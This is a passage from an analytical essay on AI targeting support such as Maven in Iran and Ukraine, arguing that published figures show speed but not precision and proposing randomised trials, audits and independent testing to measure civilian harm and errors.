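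The first-day figure averages one target every 86 seconds. Planners had been adding to the list since before the war, and some entries were years old, so this average does not show how long anyone took to decide on a target. The average over 38 days was about 340 targets a day, a third of the first day's pace. A prepared list would produce that pattern with or without AI, because forces strike the fixed sites first and staff then have to find mobile targets.

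The pace was still exceptional. Airwars found that the first days of bombing hit far more sites than any recent American or Israeli campaign. Manson has reported that Maven was part of this effort, with computer vision finding targets and language models speeding up the staff work around them. But the number of strikes also depends on how many aircraft and missiles are in range and how many targets a government wants to hit. The 13,000 targets are all those that American forces struck, whether or not software proposed them.

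Much less is known about accuracy. The school at Minab was not a legitimate military target, although the White House said every target was, and reporters found other destroyed civilian buildings. Iranian authorities said in the first two weeks that the attacks had killed more than 1,200 people, a total that does not separate soldiers from civilians or American strikes from Israeli ones. A 1% error rate would mean 130 wrong targets out of the 13,000, but the actual rate can't be calculated from the known mistakes, because wrong targets are investigated mainly when many people die or a journalist reaches the site.

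A count of targets also does not show what the strikes achieved. A missile can hit the right building after the equipment inside has been moved. Jon Bateman, who interviewed Manson and once worked for the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, compared such totals with the body counts of earlier wars, which the Pentagon mistook for progress. Bateman, who studies AI professionally, said he was still "really not sure" how the military was using it in Iran.

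### Points of interest in Ukraine

Ukraine provides some of the strongest evidence that AI support can help an army at war. After Russia's invasion in February 2022, the US XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian forces and passed their locations to Ukraine as "points of interest". The early software had not been trained on images of snow or of tanks in Ukraine, so the Americans gathered new ones and had companies retrain the software, sometimes overnight. By May the corps was sending locations frequently. Kraus reports 70 on some days and 267 on the busiest, or one every five and a half minutes.

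Manson says the time between an American detection and a Ukrainian response was sometimes only seconds. That is a best case, and it measures the time until a response began, not until a shell landed. Each location the Americans shared was also slightly imprecise, because Washington wanted to avoid handing over what would legally count as a target. Ukrainian staffs therefore often had more work to do before firing.

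That summer Ukraine received sixteen HIMARS launchers, which fire satellite-guided missiles. In *Command & Deploy*, another review of Manson's book, David writes that he and other analysts credited the launchers with helping to turn the war and did not know that Maven was finding targets for them. The launchers and the software probably depended on each other, because hitting a distant target requires both its location and a missile that can reach it. The number of Russian depots destroyed therefore doesn't show how much Maven contributed, and the precision of the strikes came largely from the missiles.

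The figure of 267 is also the number of locations sent, not targets hit. Measuring accuracy would require data on how many of those locations Ukraine attacked and what its crews found there.

These figures are for an American system and do not transfer to Delta, the system Ukraine's forces use. Delta gives units a shared picture of the battlefield, so much of any time it saves may come from sharing reports rather than from machine learning. Researchers could measure its effect by comparing how long similar units with and without Delta take to get from a drone operator's first sighting to the first shot. The rapid growth in Ukraine's drone numbers complicates this comparison, because a unit with a drone already overhead can strike sooner whatever software it uses.

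### Which claims the record supports

*Point, click, destroy*, a third review of Manson's book, gives the clearest comparison of speed. It describes a man who took 40 seconds to notice a person on a video feed. When the team ran Maven on the same feed, it detected the person in under a second. Because the footage and task were the same, the gap reflects a difference between the man and Maven. But one video cannot give an average, and the review does not include how often Maven mistook things like bushes and shadows for people.

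| Claim | Best public evidence | How far it holds |
|---|---|---|
| Software spots objects faster than people | The test on one video | Very likely true, but says nothing about false alarms |
| Staffs with AI support handle more targets a day | 267 points in a day in Ukraine; the opening of the Iran war | The pace is real; the software's share of it is unknown |
| AI support shortens the time from detection to strike | Manson's report of seconds in Ukraine | True of some cases; no average |
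| AI support makes strikes more precise | Statements by companies and officials | Not shown in Somalia, Gaza, Iran or Ukraine |
| AI support leads to more civilian deaths | More strikes and deaths in Somalia; officers' accounts from Gaza | Plausible where it adds strikes; not separated from looser rules |

Supporters of quick fielding therefore have better evidence for speed than for precision, and they should not use evidence of one to argue for the other. Critics have good evidence that some armies attacked more targets and killed more civilians after adopting these systems, but not that the software made the average strike less accurate. A government could settle the question by publishing the two error rates, and it would have good reason to do so if the software does protect civilians.

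Armed forces have more incentive to publish figures on speed than on errors, because a large number of targets looks like success while publishing an error rate means admitting mistakes. In Somalia, less information about the precision of strikes is becoming public. US Africa Command had counted at least 104 strikes there in 2026 by the start of December, according to *US Has Launched at Least 104 Airstrikes in Somalia This Year* (DeCamp, 2026). The command stopped sharing casualty estimates and assessments of civilian harm in 2025, so a before-and-after study of these strikes would have to rely even more on local reports.

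## What evidence would show an operational benefit

Counts of targets can mislead the forces that publish them as well as the public. In 1941, David Bensusan-Butt, a British civil servant, compared bomber crews' reports of successful attacks on Germany with more than 600 photographs taken during the raids. Of the crews who said they had attacked their target, only about a third had come within five miles of it. The Royal Air Force knew how many aircraft it had sent and how many bombs they had dropped, but neither number showed whether the bombing worked.

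### Activity and outcomes

The numbers of targets processed, staff saved and minutes spent per plan are measures of activity. Outcomes include correct identifications, mission success, friendly losses, civilian harm and errors caught before anyone acts on them. The case for wider use of AI decision support relies mostly on measures of activity. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, for example, expect their proposed tools to make planning faster and more flexible with fewer people "while maintaining quality". Checking whether quality holds up would require measuring outcomes separately.

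| Activity measure | How it can improve while operations get worse | Outcome to record beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Targets processed per day | Staff add doubtful targets because they are easy to find | Share of a random sample that was correctly identified |
| Staff saved | The people cut are the ones who caught mistakes | Errors caught before action, and errors found afterwards |
| Minutes per plan | Units have to repair the plan in the field | Missions that achieved their aim; friendly losses |
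| Recommendations accepted | Reviewers stop checking | Share of deliberately planted errors that they catch |

Mission success must be defined before the mission starts. If the aim of striking a fuel depot is to stop an armoured brigade, the strike succeeds when the brigade runs short of fuel. Destroying the depot may not achieve this, because the brigade may have another. Friendly losses and civilian deaths are the most important measures, but they are rare and also depend on the enemy, so they change too slowly to guide a decision about software.

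### Randomised exercises

An exercise can show whether a tool causes an improvement if chance decides who uses it. It could run like this:

1. Independent testers prepare cases whose right answers they know, and keep them from the developer.
2. They assign cases at random to teams working with their usual software and teams working with the AI tool. They also run the tool on every case with nobody correcting it.
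3. Half the teams start with the tool and half without it, so that practice does not favour either method.
4. Everyone gets the same data and the same time.
5. Evaluators score the final decisions without knowing who or what produced them. Someone first puts every plan into the same format, because the layout could give the software away.
6. The testers analyse the results by rules they wrote down beforehand.

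The Air Force's DASH sprints did not vary the order of the tests, since crews always worked without the software first. Scoring the machine alone, and again with human reviewers, shows whether the reviewers raise or lower its accuracy.

Medical researchers have done this on a large scale. In Sweden, the MASAI trial randomly assigned women having breast X-rays to the usual reading by two radiologists or to a process in which AI decided which images needed two readers and marked suspicious areas. Among the first 80,000 women, the AI process cut the number of readings by 44%. That is a measure of activity, but the researchers also reported that the AI process found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.1 for the usual reading, with the same rate of false alarms. Results from the full trial in 2026 covered cancers that appeared between screenings, many of which the readers might have missed.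 There were 1.55 of these per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the researchers concluded from the results that the process with fewer readings was not meaningfully worse.

Military testers have less practice with experiments of this kind, and the testing practices reviewed in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* do not include them. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* argues that a tool that works well on its own but confuses its operators does not justify confidence.

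### Running a tool silently

Exercises use prepared data, which are usually cleaner than data in a war. A headquarters can test a tool on real data by giving it the live feeds and recording its recommendations without showing them to the staff, who work as before.

After a month, analysts compare the two sets of decisions. If the staff and the tool agree on 900 vehicles and disagree on 100, the analysts investigate all 100 disagreements, since at least one side is wrong in each. They also check a random sample of the 900, because the staff and the tool may both have relied on the same outdated record.

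Before a silent trial, in which staff do not see the tool's output, somebody has to decide when a warning should be passed on to them. If the tool flags a planned target as a school, a monitor must record what the staff had decided without the warning, then warn them at once. A silent trial also cannot show how people will use the tool, including whether reviewers would read its warnings or stop checking for errors themselves.

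### Introducing a tool unit by unit

Armed forces seldom give new software to every unit on the same day, so they can test its effect by choosing the order at random. With 12 brigades, three might receive the tool each month for four months. In each of the first three months, analysts would compare the brigades that have the tool with those still waiting.

The comparison in Somalia could not separate the effect of Maven's arrival from that of the looser rules on strikes. If brigades received the tool in random order, a change in the rules would affect brigades with and without it in the same month. With only twelve brigades, chance could still put the best ones first, and officers who move between brigades may take the new habits with them.

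Kaiser Permanente, an American hospital group, introduced a computer warning for deteriorating patients at 19 hospitals on different dates between 2016 and 2019. Nurses at a central site reviewed each warning before calling the ward. The group measured deaths as well as the number of warnings it sent. Among patients whose records reached the warning threshold, deaths within 30 days were about 16% lower at hospitals already using the system, after adjusting for differences between patients.

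### Checking a random sample in depth

Random audits of approved targets can show whether reviewers are missing more errors, but not which real launchers the staff rejected or never saw. To find those, auditors should also sample rejected nominations and imagery with no nominations. They should not know whether a person or the software proposed each target.

Two audit teams can also estimate how many errors neither of them found. Suppose both separately check the same 500 nominations. The first finds 30 wrong, the second finds 24, and 18 are on both lists. The second team found 18 of the first team's 30, or 60%, so it probably found about 60% of all the errors. Since it found 24, the total is about 40. Together the teams found 36, so about four remain. The estimate is too low if both teams tend to miss the same errors, for example because they consult the same old database.

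Auditors can test reviewers by planting errors. Airport security does this by adding fictional weapons to X-ray images of real bags and by sending undercover testers through checkpoints. In 2015 ABC News reported that such testers had gotten mock explosives or banned weapons past American screeners in 67 of 70 attempts. The number of passengers screened each day does not measure how often screeners miss weapons. A headquarters that plants a false target needs a reliable way to remove it before anyone can fire.

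### How many cases a trial needs

A trial that is too small can miss a real benefit or mistake luck for one. Suppose reviewers wrongly identify 10% of objects without a tool, and its developers say it will cut that to 5%. For error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of cases needed in each group is roughly

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] ÷ (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance level, at which a useless tool would appear to make a difference in one trial in 20. The 0.84 corresponds to 80% power, so the trial would detect a real fall of this size four times in five. This makes *n* 7.84 × 0.1375 ÷ 0.0025, or about 430 cases in each group. A trial with 50 cases per group would detect the same fall about one time in six.

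| Error rate without and with the tool | Cases per group | Errors expected without and with it |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 5% | 430 | 43 and 22 |
| 10% and 8% | 3,200 | 320 and 256 |
| 1% and 0.5% | 4,700 | 47 and 23 |
| 0.1% and 0.05% | 47,000 | 47 and 24 |

To show that a tool halves an error rate, testers need about 45 errors in the group that doesn't use it, however rare the errors are. If one strike in 1,000 hits a school or a hospital, they would need 94,000 strikes across both groups, seven times the number of targets American forces hit in the first 38 days of the war with Iran.

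These numbers are right only if cases are independent, but one careless team can make many of the errors. To correct for this, statisticians multiply the sample size by 1 + (*m* − 1)*r*, where *m* is the number of cases per team and *r* is how similar results are within a team, from 0 to 1. With 20 cases per team and an *r* of 0.05, the multiplier is 1.95, so the trial needs about 840 cases, or 42 teams, per group. Adding teams helps more than giving each team more cases.

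### Near misses

A near miss is an error that someone catches before it does harm, such as when a lawyer removes a clinic from the target list an hour before the strike. Near misses are far more common than wrongful strikes, so a study that counts them can produce results sooner. If they occur in 5% of nominations, about 900 nominations per group are enough to detect a drop by half.

However, a fall in near misses, like a fall in the override rate, may mean that reviewers have stopped checking properly. Near misses also differ from the errors that get through, which may be ones that nobody could have spotted on the screen.

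Individual reports are also useful. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots but had no way to warn other airlines. In 1976 the United States set up a national system for confidential reports and had NASA run it, because pilots feared reporting mistakes to the regulator that could punish them. Like United, the analyst who noticed changes at the school in Minab in 2019 had a warning that did not reach the people who needed it.

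A House subcommittee proposed a similar system for military AI in May 2026. According to the law firm Wiley's *New AI Incident Reporting Program Proposed for DOD* (2026), it would cover events in which AI causes unintended harm or foreseeably could, so near misses would count. Soldiers, civilian staff and contractors could all report. The draft's only protection for contractors is that they would not lose business because of the report alone. The program appears in the House committee's version of the defence bill, as published by Bill Sponsor, a site that tracks legislation. The House passed its bill 216 to 212 in July, according to the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, but Congress had not enacted a final version by early December.

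### A trial for a target-checking tool

The trial below would test whether reviewers approve fewer wrong targets when they use a tool that searches newer images, other databases and public sources for signs that a nominated target is civilian. Maven has done roughly this since the Minab strike.

| Element | Choice |
|---|---|
| Cases | 800 real sites whose true use testers have established; 160 are wrong nominations, such as a barracks that became a clinic |
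| Reviewers | 40 two-person teams who do this job already |
| Method | Each team reviews 20 sites with the tool and 20 others without it, in random order; every site gets one review of each kind |
| Baseline | The same staff, records, time and ordinary search software, without the tool |
| Machine alone | The tool checks all 800 sites, and its flags count as final decisions |
| Stress | Ten teams work in normal conditions, ten with three minutes per site instead of ten, ten with late or missing data, and ten against a team planting false information |
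| Main outcome | Share of the wrong nominations that reviewers approve |
| Scoring | By people outside the command and the company, who do not know which decisions involved the tool |

A pilot would measure the share of wrong nominations that reviewers now approve. If that share is 40% and the tool is meant to halve it, the formula requires about 80 wrong nominations for each method. The design has 160 to allow for differences between teams and to give some information about each stress condition.

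The reviews would take about 440 hours of staff time, and establishing the truth about 800 sites, at two hours each, would take another 1,600. The total is about a year's work for one person, which is modest for a tool that may check thousands of targets.

The testers should set the pass mark before anyone sees a result. The tool might pass if the share of wrong nominations approved falls by at least ten percentage points and the 95% confidence interval excludes zero. The share of correct targets that reviewers reject should not rise by more than five percentage points, since a tool that flags every nomination would prevent wrong approvals but also block most correct ones. If reviewers do worse with the tool under one kind of stress, the command should not use it in those conditions until testers find out why in a larger test.

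Results would count against the tool if it fell short of the pass mark, or if it passed but reviewers using it caught fewer of the errors it didn't flag. Suppose the tool flags 120 of the 160 wrong nominations. Reviewers using it catch 108 of those 120 but only ten of the 40 it missed. Without it, they catch 24 of those 40 and 96 of all 160. The tool raises the total caught from 96 to 118, which is enough to pass. But its users have started to treat the absence of a flag as clearance, and an enemy who learned what the tool misses could exploit that. A command that saw this pattern should change the screen and the training, then repeat the trial.

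Even a good result would need confirmation, because reviewers who know that one site in five is wrong will look harder than staff who see one mistake a week. The next steps would be a silent run at a working headquarters, then a staggered introduction.

### Secrecy, adaptation and self-assessment

Secrecy makes it harder to publish results but need not prevent it. A force can keep the sites, sensors and software secret and still release the number of cases, the error rates with and without the tool, and the name of the body that did the scoring. It would probably withhold the error rates in snow or against decoys, because an enemy could learn from them what to try. Congressional staff with security clearances could still see those rates.

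An enemy will adapt after the trial ends, so a headquarters has to keep measuring whether the tool helps. It can do this without withdrawing the tool. For a random 5% of nominations, reviewers would record their verdict, then see the tool's output and decide whether to change their verdict. If the changes stop improving the verdicts, the tool no longer helps.

Developers who test their own products have a stake in the result, and they usually test on data like their own. In 2021 researchers at the University of Michigan checked a model that hundreds of hospitals were already using to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Its maker, Epic, had reported that the model would rank a patient with sepsis above one without it 76% to 83% of the time. The researchers measured 63%, where guessing would give 50%. At the threshold they tested, the model missed two-thirds of the patients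 with sepsis, even though it raised alerts for 18% of all hospital stays. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* recommends independent audits, and contracts that let the military inspect the models it buys.

### Who could run such trials

The Pentagon's natural choice to test for an operational benefit would be the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, whose office judges whether weapons work in realistic conditions and reports to both the defence secretary and Congress. Congress created the office in 1983, after the M16 rifle had malfunctioned in Vietnam and an anti-aircraft gun called Sergeant York had done badly in tests. The Pentagon cancelled the gun in 1985 after further tests, having spent about $1.8 billion on it.

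In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office. He said the cuts would remove redundant work and save $300 million a year, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The office's civilian posts fell from 126, of which 106 were filled, to 30. By January 2026 the number had risen to 45, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a report by Congress's audit office, the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The group for land warfare had five posts, down from 19.

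The office's workload shrank less than its staff. It oversaw 265 programs in fiscal year 2024 and 173 in 2025, so the number per post rose from about two to nearly four. GAO accepts that the changes streamlined some processes. But the remaining staff told its auditors that they each had to oversee more programs, some in fields they did not know, and that the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented shortfalls had grown. They also lost access to test data for about two months, when work stopped on a support contract, and had fewer secure rooms for classified work. Similar problems would hamper a trial of a targeting tool, which would depend on classified data. In its *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), DOT&E says that it continued to provide rigorous and independent evaluations.

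Programs can also avoid the office's scrutiny by taking a fast-track acquisition path called the middle tier. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*, reports that in February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15 of roughly 110 programs on that path. Moving faster does not have to mean testing less. In December 2025 GAO recommended bringing testers into programs earlier and testing in repeated rounds, which would suit software that changes every week. The Pentagon fully agreed with seven of the 13 recommendations and partly with five. None had been carried out by August, according to a letter to Hegseth from two Democrats in Congress, published by the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026).

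The results are also now harder for outsiders to see. By the end of July 2026 the office had removed its annual reports from its public web pages, and readers now need a Defense Department identity card to get them there. An official said adversaries could use AI to profile American weaknesses from the reports, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). That concern is plausible because AI is good at combining scattered details, but the reports were unclassified, many had been public for years, and POGO has posted copies.

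Congress has begun to respond. The defence act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to request enough money for the office to do its legal duties, but the two Democrats say the Pentagon is not doing so. The latest U.S. House draft of the next act includes a section on the office's deputy directors and the availability of its annual reports. The House committee's earlier wording would have required enough senior deputies to supervise the work but set no minimum for the staff who examine individual programs.
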